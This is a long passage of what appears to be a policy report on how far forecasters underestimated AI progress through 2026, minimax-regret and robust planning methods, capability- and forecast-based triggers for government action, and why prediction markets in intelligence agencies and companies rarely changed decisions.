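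Since early 2025, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared forecasts with results, including some of his own from the expert panel. The table shows a selection from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*:

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
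| Most forecasters: length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026 |

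According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem that year at 5 per cent. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found while working with Claude. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 5 per cent chance, about one in 20 should happen, so this miss would mean little if so many other forecasts had not missed in the same direction.

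The 2023 adversarial collaboration included an indicator question on whether AI would solve a problem of this kind by 2030, and these results are also relevant to it. Both sides said a solution would barely change their forecasts of catastrophe. The institute could now ask them whether those forecasts have changed.

Some people expected AI to progress faster than it has. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. Bold public predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September, and only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four were too optimistic, including the prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.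 The site deliberately collects the boldest claims, so these results are better evidence about famous people's boldest predictions than about forecasters in general.

A forecast can also look worse partway through than at the end. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, up from five, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described the forecast as much too conservative. In November, METR's estimate for public models was up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, which is close to Cotra's original prediction.

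### Why they missed, and how to use the forecasts

Todd blames his errors partly on AI beginning to improve faster in 2024. For a while nobody could tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected for both. If others made the same mistakes, recent forecasts may need little adjustment, and a minister should prefer them to old ones.

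A deeper problem may be that good forecasters start by assuming that things rarely change. This works well for wars and elections, but it would keep failing for AI as long as progress stays fast or speeds up. In that case, the ministry should raise even new forecasts of AI's abilities. However, some experts told Alexander that they saw no special problem with AI forecasts. The misses are also less independent than they look, because they all involve the same fast-improving technology. On this view, raising every forecast would be overreacting to a single surprise.

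In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who took trends seriously predicted AI's abilities well and politics badly. *AI 2027*, for example, predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the leading Chinese companies still compete with one another. If Nardo is right, the ministry shouldn't assume that someone who foresaw the progress in mathematics will also foresee how unions or voters react to layoffs. Tetlock's results also suggest that accuracy varies by subject, since his nuclear experts had an advantage on one subject and his border experts had none.

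Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's tests with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what AI could complete in OpenAI's real research work, and 41 times what it could complete in Google's. If so, forecasters could have greatly underestimated test scores without being wrong about the economy. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that there hasn't been one.

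The ministry's $90 million system is worth building if the chance of rapid progress is above 30 per cent, which is odds of 3 to 7. The economists' 14 per cent is odds of about 1 to 6, so the ministry would have to multiply their odds by 2.6 to reach that threshold. It would have to multiply the odds by 1.7 if it started from the 20 per cent that the expert panel gave in February 2026. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress over the past two years, so a correction of that size is easy to defend for a forecast of what AI will be able to do. There is no similar record of forecasters underestimating job losses, so the ministry has much less reason to raise its advisers' estimates of how many people would lose their jobs if progress is rapid.

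## Choosing a plan and setting the triggers that revise it

Even after the ministry corrects its forecasts for past errors, some advisers' estimates may remain above the break-even probability and others' below it, and the budget closes in March. The ministry can then look for an option that would have acceptable results whichever advisers are right, and decide in advance what evidence would make it revise the plan.

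### Comparing regrets

Suppose the government is considering a national version of the ministry's system. It can wait. It can take a modular measure, which means passing the law and opening the payment offices now, and adding the rest later if necessary. Or it can take the full measure and build everything at once. The table gives invented results in billions of dollars, where zero means that the government loses nothing:

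| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −20 | −100 |
| Modular measure | −5 | −8 | −40 |
| Full measure | −40 | −15 | −10 |

Each option is best in one future. The regret of an option is how much worse it does in a given future than the best option for that future. If progress takes off, the best possible result is −10, so waiting, at −100, has a regret of 90. If progress slows, the best result is 0, so the full measure has a regret of 40. The complete set is:

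| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 12 | 90 | 90 |
| Modular measure | 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Full measure | 40 | 7 | 0 | 40 |

Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the government takes the option with the smallest maximum regret. Here that is the modular measure, at 30. (Comparing worst results wouldn't separate the modular measure from the full one, because both can lose $40 billion.)

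The modular measure also does best on average if the government uses the economists' probabilities of 39 per cent for slow progress, 47 per cent for moderate and 14 per cent for rapid. Its expected loss is $11.3 billion (0.39 × 5 + 0.47 × 8 + 0.14 × 40), compared with $23.4 billion for waiting and $24.1 billion for the full measure.

Someone who thinks take-off much likelier than 14 per cent may still prefer the full measure. If progress doesn't take off, and the other two futures keep their ratio of 39 to 47, the modular measure is $19.7 billion better on average. If progress does take off, it is $30 billion worse. With t for the probability of take-off, the full measure is better when

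t × 30 > (1 − t) × 19.7, which means t > 40 per cent.

The threshold depends on what people expect if there is no take-off. It is 19 per cent for someone who rules out slow progress, and 54 per cent for someone who thinks progress must either slow or take off. Waiting is the best option only for someone who is at least about 82 per cent sure of slow progress, assuming the ratio between the probabilities of the other two futures stays the same. So a sceptic who gives slow progress a 70 per cent chance and a worried adviser who gives take-off a 35 per cent chance could both support the modular measure.

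The ministry can also use regret to choose among its original options, which it had compared across GO-Science's five scenarios. Building nothing has a maximum regret of $210 million, in Transformation Economy. The maximum is $90 million for building everything and $50 million for building payments first, both in Slow Burn. A minister who refuses to put probabilities on the scenarios would therefore build payments first, the option with the smallest maximum regret.

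However, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the rule's recommendation. Suppose an official adds a crash programme to the national options, with results of −200, −100 and +5. This raises the best possible result under take-off from −10 to +5. The modular measure's maximum regret rises to 45, while the full measure's stays at 40, so the recommendation switches to the full measure. The rule also ignores probabilities, so it gives the same answer even to someone who is 99 per cent sure that progress will slow. A ministry should therefore leave out options it would never take, and check the result against the range of probabilities its advisers hold.

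### Planning without agreed probabilities

Three futures fit in a table, but a real programme depends on dozens of uncertain quantities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND describe what became known as robust decision making. In outline, analysts:

1. Agree with the people affected on goals, options and uncertainties, and build a computer model that connects them.
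2. Run every option through thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Search the runs in which an option fails for a few simple conditions that most of them share.
4. Redesign the option to cope with those conditions, and run it again.
5. Show decision-makers the trade-offs that remain, and ask how likely the failure conditions would have to be before another option was better.

The method leaves probabilities until the end, which makes them easier to agree on. Advisers who would argue for months over whether take-off has a 5 or a 25 per cent chance may quickly agree that the chance is below 40 per cent. The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method in its 2012 study of the Colorado River basin to find the combinations of low flow and long drought in which the existing system would fail.

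Water managers have good models of rivers, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI affects employment. Anything the model leaves out will be missing from all of its thousands of runs. The labour ministry would probably learn more from a rough model with ten uncertain inputs, which its advisers can argue about, than from an elaborate one.

Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, needs no model. It starts from an existing plan. Planners list the plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would fail without them, and vulnerable, meaning they could plausibly turn out false within the plan's lifetime. For each of these, they look for signposts that would show the assumption failing, shaping actions that would help keep it true, and hedging actions that would prepare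 for its failure.

A plan to help workers only once layoffs appear in the statistics assumes, as Sarma and colleagues point out, that disruption will unfold over years. This assumption is load-bearing because the plan has no way to handle a million layoffs in one quarter, and an AI take-off would make the assumption false. A signpost that it is failing might be a sharp fall in junior hiring in several occupations at once. A law requiring employers to give six months' notice of mass layoffs would be a shaping action, and opening the payment offices early would be a hedging action.

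Adaptive pathways add order and timing. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot et al., 2013) has planners work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its goals, and which other actions would still be possible by then. The resulting map looks like a metro map, with actions as lines and transfer stations where a government can switch between them. The modular measure is a good first line because the government can move from it to the full measure later, whereas it can't get its money back if it starts with the full measure.

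The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the UK's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from flooding. The plan lays out several courses of action for different amounts of sea-level rise. Officials monitor ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the flood defences, and review the plan regularly. After the first ten-year review, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Officials have until 2040 to decide how to replace or upgrade the barrier, so that the new or upgraded barrier can be ready by 2070.

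That is a documented case of a government setting out in advance how it would revise a plan, then revising it. But the sea rises by only a few millimetres a year, and people agree on the measurements. A ten-year review would be useless for AI. Sarma and colleagues think that even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s.

### Values inside a robust plan

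One objection to these methods is that calling a measure "robust" hides value judgements. The modular measure looks robust in the table because somebody decided that it would lose $40 billion under take-off. If the loss were more than $50 billion, its maximum regret would exceed 40 and the rule would favour the full measure. Any such figure depends largely on a judgement about how bad it is for people to lose their jobs. The choice of futures matters as much. If slow progress is left out of the table, the full measure has the smallest maximum regret, at 7, so an official who wants that measure could get it chosen by persuading colleagues that progress can't slow.

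Critics also suspect that choosing plans for robustness favours caution. A planner can always imagine a worse future, and an option that avoids disaster in that future will look robust, no matter how much good it gives up in others. If the disaster is human extinction, almost any restriction on AI might look robust.

Defenders reply that an expected-value calculation needs the same judgements, plus disputed probabilities. Regret also includes the harm from too much caution. In the table, the full measure's maximum regret comes from a future in which the government's preparations prove unnecessary. If that waste were large enough, waiting could have the smallest maximum regret. Analysts can run the comparison once with each party's values and publish all the results.

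The reply about caution is right in principle, but it is easy to leave a restriction's hidden drawbacks out of a model. The ministry can guard against this by asking whoever most opposes a measure to describe the future in which it does the most harm, and adding that future to the table.

### The parts of a trigger

The modular measure is worth more if the government expands it in time, so the plan needs a trigger. A complete one has five parts. For the national system, they might be:

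- Indicator: the length of software task that public AI models complete half the time, as METR estimates it.
- Threshold: a length fixed in advance.
- Lead time: 12 months, which is how long it takes to expand the modular measure into the full one.
- Action: start the expansion.
- Who decides: the labour minister, within 30 days, using money that the finance ministry has already set aside.

The threshold for starting to build a system has to leave enough time to finish it. Suppose the full system takes 12 months to build, and the government wants it ready by the time AI can complete 320-hour tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the task length AI can handle have been doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace they would grow about tenfold in 12 months, so the threshold has to be about 32 hours. METR's figure for November 2026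 was already 27 hours, and it would reach 32 in less than a month. If the government set the threshold at 320 hours instead, it would start building a year too late.

A trigger can fail by going off when progress isn't taking off, or by staying silent when it is. Imagine 1,000 futures, with take-off in 140 of them, the economists' 14 per cent. A false alarm turns the modular measure into the full one for nothing, which costs $19.7 billion on average. A miss costs $30 billion. Suppose that a loose threshold would be crossed in 80 per cent of take-offs and 20 per cent of other futures, and a strict one in 60 and 5 per cent:

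| | No trigger | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-offs caught | 0 | 112 | 84 |
| Take-offs missed | 140 | 28 | 56 |
| False alarms | 0 | 172 | 43 |
| Average cost per future | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion | $2.5 billion |

For the loose threshold, the cost is 28 × 30 + 172 × 19.7 = $4,228 billion over all the futures. The loose threshold catches four take-offs in five, which sounds impressive, but the government would do no better with it than without a trigger. Take-off follows only 112 of its 284 alarms, or 39 per cent, and the full measure needs 40 per cent to be worthwhile. The strict threshold misses twice as many take-offs, but two-thirds of its alarms are real. (These figures assume that an expansion after an alarm works as well as building everything at the start. If it works less well, the trigger is worth less.)

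The loose threshold becomes useful if crossing it starts a review instead of the expansion. Suppose each review costs $100 million, and reviewers recognise three-quarters of the false alarms and never dismiss a real one. That would leave 28 misses and 43 false alarms, with 284 reviews, at an average cost of $1.7 billion. So the government should set a low threshold for a cheap response and require more evidence before an expensive one.

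### Triggers tied to what AI can do

Most existing AI triggers depend on demonstrated capability. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky proposes that AI developers and governments agree that if a model can do a particular dangerous thing, its developer must hold it back until particular safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't get that help from it. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can make the same commitment, and it is little burden if the model never arrives.

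The large AI companies have similar frameworks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes protocols for four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and harmful manipulation. Google's approach to misaligned AI was still exploratory then. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a full chapter on loss of control, with separate assessments of whether the model has reached set capability levels.

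Companies sometimes act before they have proof that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report on a product launched in 2025, defines "High" biological capability as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but treated it as High and switched on the safeguards. That makes sense if missing a real danger would do much more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. The company would presumably want stronger evidence before it stopped training a model.

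The main weakness of these triggers is that each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results, though outside testers also take part. The company can also change the rules. Google issued its framework in May 2024 and had replaced it twice by September 2025. Some revision is inevitable, because nobody could have written good thresholds in 2024 for the models of 2026. But a threshold offers the public little protection if a company can rewrite it when a model gets close to it, so a government should at least require companies to give notice of any change and the reasons for it.

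Capability is also the wrong indicator for some decisions. Sarma and colleagues point out that it suits security measures, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. The national system needs two triggers, because expanding its offices takes a year but payments can start within weeks. The government could expand the offices when AI reaches a capability threshold and begin payments when layoffs reach a set level.

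### Triggers tied to forecasts

Abaluck argues that capability triggers can come too late, because the tests may measure the wrong abilities and miss a dangerous change. In June 2026, Abaluck proposed tying regulation to forecasts instead.

A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models, called evaluators, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would forecast the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company carried on as planned. A fixed rule would combine the forecasts into one number, perhaps the highest of the separate risks. If that number crossed a threshold, the company would have to pause development of its most advanced models while people carried out an audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a set period.

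The evaluators would work in sealed computing environments and release only their probabilities, plus confidential explanations for the regulator. The companies wouldn't know which models were judging them, to make collusion harder, and hiding information could cost a company its authorisation to train or release models. Before any of this took effect, the evaluators would have to prove themselves against human forecasters on events that resolve soon. One of Abaluck's examples is how much faster a new AI model can make the training of an older one. (Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small network about 52-fold, compared with fourfold for a skilled person.)

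Abaluck does not set a threshold for action. A 10 per cent risk of extinction within a year would clearly require action, but that is far above any current estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of AI forecasts put the chance of a catastrophe, a much broader category than extinction, at 0.47 per cent by 2030. The relevant threshold is probably a fraction of a per cent. No track record can verify forecasts of risks that small, so forecasters would have to be judged by their success on the intermediate questions instead.

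The rule for ending a pause can also become circular. If regulators allow a company to resume only when they are satisfied that doing so is safe, an evaluator could reasonably report a low risk of disaster given resumption for that reason alone. Regulators would then lift the pause because of a forecast that assumed they had good grounds for lifting it. As with the safety law, they could avoid this by asking what would happen if a lottery ended the pause tomorrow. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of what each response would cause matter more for the decision than conditional forecasts, and expects the conditional forecasts to show that some action is needed but not which one.

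Forecasts can also move a long way on a single piece of evidence. In early November 2026, METR estimated that AI was greatly speeding up research at Anthropic, in a report described later in this section. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They may well be right to react so strongly, but a government that had tied its trigger to their forecast would have had to act on a report whose key evidence it couldn't see. A safer trigger would use the median of a varied panel and require it to stay above the threshold for, say, two months, if the lead time allows.

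Aid agencies already spend money based on forecasts. In forecast-based financing, which the Red Cross and others began to develop over a decade ago, an agency agrees in advance on a forecast threshold, a list of actions and a source of money. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the agency releases the money without another round of appeals. In a United Nations pilot for floods on Bangladesh's Jamuna river, a forecast of severe flooding up to ten days ahead would put the agencies on standby, and a more precise forecast five days ahead would release the funds. When the pilot was activated in July 2020, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households.

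Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) evaluated the payments in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*. Households that received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that didn't. Three months later, they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer assets and borrowed on less costly terms. The comparison households received nothing, so the study gives stronger evidence for the benefit of the cash than for the benefit of sending it before the flood rather than afterwards.

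The national system could copy the two stages and the money set aside in advance. It could also choose actions that help even after a false alarm, just as $53 is useful to a poor family even if the river doesn't flood. But rivers flood often enough for forecasters to learn how many false alarms a threshold will produce. Nobody can learn this for an AI take-off trigger, so the ministry should rely more heavily on such actions.

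### Testing two triggers against the evidence of late 2026

Sarma and colleagues say that governments should revise plans based on long timelines if AI shows it can complete multiweek software engineering projects by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. In a later chapter, they warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached a mass audience without much change in policy, and people will dispute what a threshold means when the time comes. The two positions are compatible if crossing a threshold starts a review but leaves the response open, though someone must still judge whether AI has crossed it.

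Software projects are the easier case. The 27 hours that METR reported in November come to about three and a half working days, although Faisal calls it roughly a working week. If "multiweek" means at least two weeks, or 80 hours, AI hasn't reached the threshold. It would do so around May 2027 if the estimates kept doubling every 3.6 months.

The answer changes if "can complete" means more than half the time, or if the projects have to be real ones. Naam estimated that September's benchmark scores implied tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. That was 133 times what AI achieved in OpenAI's own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times what it achieved in Google's (about 9 minutes). On that reading, AI is years away from the trigger at any plausible rate of growth. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, while real work is full of unclear instructions and judgement.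 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

It is much harder to say whether AI has automated half of AI research, because there are many ways to measure that share. By one measure, it easily has. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, or three-quarters of the total.

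OpenAI also found that agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers gave them (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The agents monitored training runs well but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research and which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

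A government might care more about whether research is getting faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but progress may depend on more than code. METR tried to measure the overall effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues' summary, METR thinks Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If so, AI is responsible for 0.7 / 1.7, or about 41 per cent, of Anthropic's current progress. The same calculation for METR's range gives about 20 to 60 per cent.

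In October, by contrast, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. Some components were becoming automated, but people were still involved. Decrypt reported that month that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists build its successors, which is compatible with the October finding. That interview could have set off a trigger that mentioned "recursive self-improvement" without defining it.

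| What "more than half of AI research" could mean | Evidence | Has the trigger fired? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more days of work than people do | 75% at OpenAI | Yes |
| AI finishes most of the tasks it receives without help | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI | Nearly |
| AI is responsible for most of the pace of progress | About 41% at Anthropic, with a wide range | Probably not |
| Most code changes need no human contribution | About 12% at Google DeepMind | No |
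| AI chooses most research directions | People still set priorities at OpenAI | No |

A trigger's wording should depend on the action it prompts. Sarma and colleagues ask only for a review of long-timeline assumptions. That is cheap, so a ministry could reasonably count OpenAI's 75 per cent as enough and hold the review now. Expanding the national system would cost billions of dollars, so the ministry should want evidence that research is accelerating at more than one company before doing so.

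A ministry that ties a trigger to the automation of AI research also needs a right to see the evidence. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so that competitors would not benefit from it. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share such figures on their own, and suggest common standards, set through an industry agreement or arrangements with government. Until those standards exist, the ministry is relying on the companies to report that they have crossed the trigger.

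## Getting forecasts used in companies and governments

A trigger tied to a forecast achieves nothing if the people who control the budget never read the forecast. From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, where about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) quotes an insider's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the results.

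Poor accuracy probably doesn't explain this. One study found the market more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, though critics dispute the comparison because the reports rarely gave numbers and readers had to judge what probability each one implied. But some analysts never considered the evidence. One told the interviewers that they hadn't known the market was valuable and had assumed its users were bored colleagues without a real job.

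### Why good forecasts go unused

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials who knew about the market or about the IARPA tournament that produced the superforecasters. When asked how to make such programmes last, 15 talked about bureaucratic obstacles, 14 about decision-makers' lack of interest, and 12 about people not knowing how accurate the forecasts were. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and two mentioned distrust of unfamiliar methods. Many of the officials had links to forecasting projects, so these are the views of sympathetic insiders and may not be typical of intelligence staff.

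Many forecasts were about questions that nobody had to decide. One official found them "interesting, but not immediately relevant". Another argued that most important choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. That may often be true, but the labour ministry's $90 million system has a break-even probability of 30 per cent, so forecasts of 20 and 40 per cent would lead to opposite choices. An official can't see this unless someone has worked out the threshold, which a market price doesn't include.

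Forecasts can also arrive too late. By the time the biosecurity study by Williams and colleagues came out, a model had already matched expert virologists, so a regulator relying on the study would have had no advance warning.

Even a timely forecast is hard to use if readers don't know the reasons for it. One official said that readers struggled to interpret the market's probabilities because nobody had systematically collected the logic behind them. Few interviewees thought this was the main obstacle, but when asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most wanted an explanation of the method, and several wanted to know who the forecasters were.

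Some forecasts threaten people's standing. The prediction market weighted junior and senior analysts' views equally, and one official suspected that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. No office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports, so nobody had to overcome this resistance. The National Intelligence Council took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA, which decided that running a permanent service wasn't its job. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

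### Prediction markets inside companies

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and a materials company that the published version of the paper calls Firm X:

| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005 to 2007 | 2010 | 2008 to 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | A hand-picked group |
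| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, such as launch dates | Weekly sales and the appeal of new car features | The economy, commodity prices and politics |
| Squared error compared with the company's own experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8 to 9% lower |

The Ford result is the most impressive, because Ford's traders beat the official sales forecasts the company uses to plan production. But it covers only six vehicle models over 13 weeks, and chance could explain it (p = 0.10). At the other two companies, the "experts" were mostly employees the organisers had asked to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and they may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecasters.

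Traders in Google's internal prediction market were too optimistic about the company. They overpriced contracts on projects finishing on schedule by about 24 percentage points. New recruits, people working on the project and their friends were especially optimistic. When Google's share price rose by 2 per cent, contracts on good outcomes typically cost three or four points more the next day. More experienced traders bet against these errors, which had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied. A manager who starts a market should therefore be sceptical of its early prices, at least on the company's own deadlines.

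A few decisions did change. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had given the goal very poor odds. At a company-wide meeting, another executive joked about the lack of "brown-nosing" and said that management had looked into the problem and changed its plans. Google made the hire that quarter. Ford announced in 2011 that it had dropped a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner partly because of trading in its features market. That market was the least accurate in the study, but its traders mostly overrated features, so a feature that even they expected to be unpopular was probably a bad idea.

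Most corporate prediction markets haven't lasted. Robin Hanson remarked that whether they "worked" depends on what one means, since the companies discontinued them (Information Transfer Economics, 2015). Google's first market closed after its founders left, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Employees started a second one in 2020 and collected over 175,000 predictions in about a year, but those who spoke to the blog saw no sign that executives took much notice. Staff seemed to use it most often to work out when they would have to return to the office. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwartz, 2024) also describes trouble turning the predictions into something decision-makers could act on.

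A company often can't ask its employees about the things it most wants to know. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said that everyone who saw a prediction market's odds on a secret acquisition would become an insider under securities law. Google also kept its advertising revenue out of its first prediction market.

Managers may also dislike the forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management closed or restricted a market after traders predicted problems with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known disaster. The managers may have had respectable motives, such as keeping up morale or avoiding an early disclosure to shareholders. They may also have preferred that nobody could measure their performance before the project ended. For *Have Corporate Prediction Markets Had Their Heyday?* (2015), Wolfram interviewed several dozen executives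 and found that management often didn't trust the markets and that companies had become more interested in big data.

Accuracy alone won't keep a company's prediction market running, and may even get it shut down sooner. Before opening one, a company should decide what it will do if employees predict that the chief executive's favourite project will fail.

### The record in government

Governments have also had to deal with public opinion. In 2003, the US defence research agency DARPA cancelled its Policy Analysis Market almost immediately, after an outcry over letting people bet on national security. The intelligence agencies later had traders use points instead of money.

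Other programmes have survived longer, but there is little public evidence that they changed decisions:

| Programme | What it produced | Intended readers | Decision known to have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence prediction market, 2010 to 2020 | 190,000 forecasts | Intelligence analysts and policymakers | None |
| Cosmic Bazaar, UK, from 2020 | More than 10,000 forecasts in its first year | Intelligence analysts and officials | None made public |
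| INFER, US | Crowd forecasts on technology and security | US government policy staff | No well-documented case |
| Coast Guard scenarios, US, from the late 1990s | Scenarios and long-term strategies | Senior officers | Probably, on tracking ships |

*The Economist* reported in 2021 that 1,300 people from 41 British government departments and several allied countries had taken part in Cosmic Bazaar. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, call it a success that shows the US could do the same. Cosmic Bazaar does show that officials will make forecasts if they have a convenient place to do it. It is much harder to tell whether ministers act on the results, because so much intelligence work is secret.

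INFER grew out of CSET's forecasting site, Foretell. It later moved to RAND, where it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A policy research organisation seems a sensible place for it, because the staff already write for officials and can put a forecast next to an analysis of the options. But the move alone doesn't give officials a reason to ask for the forecasts.

*Learning from the Future*, Peter Scoblic's 2020 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, describes how the Coast Guard used scenarios without a crowd of forecasters. The service began with Project Long View in the late 1990s, and from 2003 it repeated the exercise roughly every four years as Project Evergreen. Participants in the first round looked for strategies that would be useful in several different futures, and concluded that the service needed to know far more about ships approaching the United States. This became a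 priority after the attacks of September 2001. Scoblic argues that the earlier work helped the Coast Guard adapt. That is plausible, but almost any government would have wanted to track ships better after such an attack, so the exercise may have affected how quickly the policy was adopted more than whether it was.

The Coast Guard had a clear advantage over the prediction market because the officers who worked on the scenarios were in the organisation that would carry out the strategies. Ciocca and colleagues give the lack of a clear user as one reason earlier US forecasting programmes died out.

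The best public example of a forecast influencing a decision in AI is small. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, which helped persuade Open Philanthropy to offer grants for better ones. Forecasting groups also advise AI companies and government agencies privately, so the full record may be better than the public one, but outsiders can't check this.

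### Practices that seem to help

Nobody has compared forecasting programmes that follow a particular set of practices with similar ones that don't. The best available evidence is advice from insiders and a handful of cases, which mostly agree.

Each forecast needs a named person who will make the decision it informs, and that person should help write the question. Several officials interviewed by Samotin and colleagues thought a programme needs a senior "champion" who asks for the forecasts. One said of the alternative that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". At Ford, the people running the features market knew the company had to decide which features to build.

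The reasons should arrive with the number, on one page if possible. For the labour ministry, that page might say:

- Question: will there be large job losses by 2030 if the ministry builds nothing?
- Forecast: 35 per cent, up from 25 per cent in March.
- Threshold: the system is worth building above 30 per cent.
- Main reason for the rise: companies that adopted AI early have cut junior hiring again.
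- Best argument against: hiring also fell at companies that don't use AI.
- Forecasters: 20 people, with a link to their past scores.
- Decision: the budget director will decide on 15 June.

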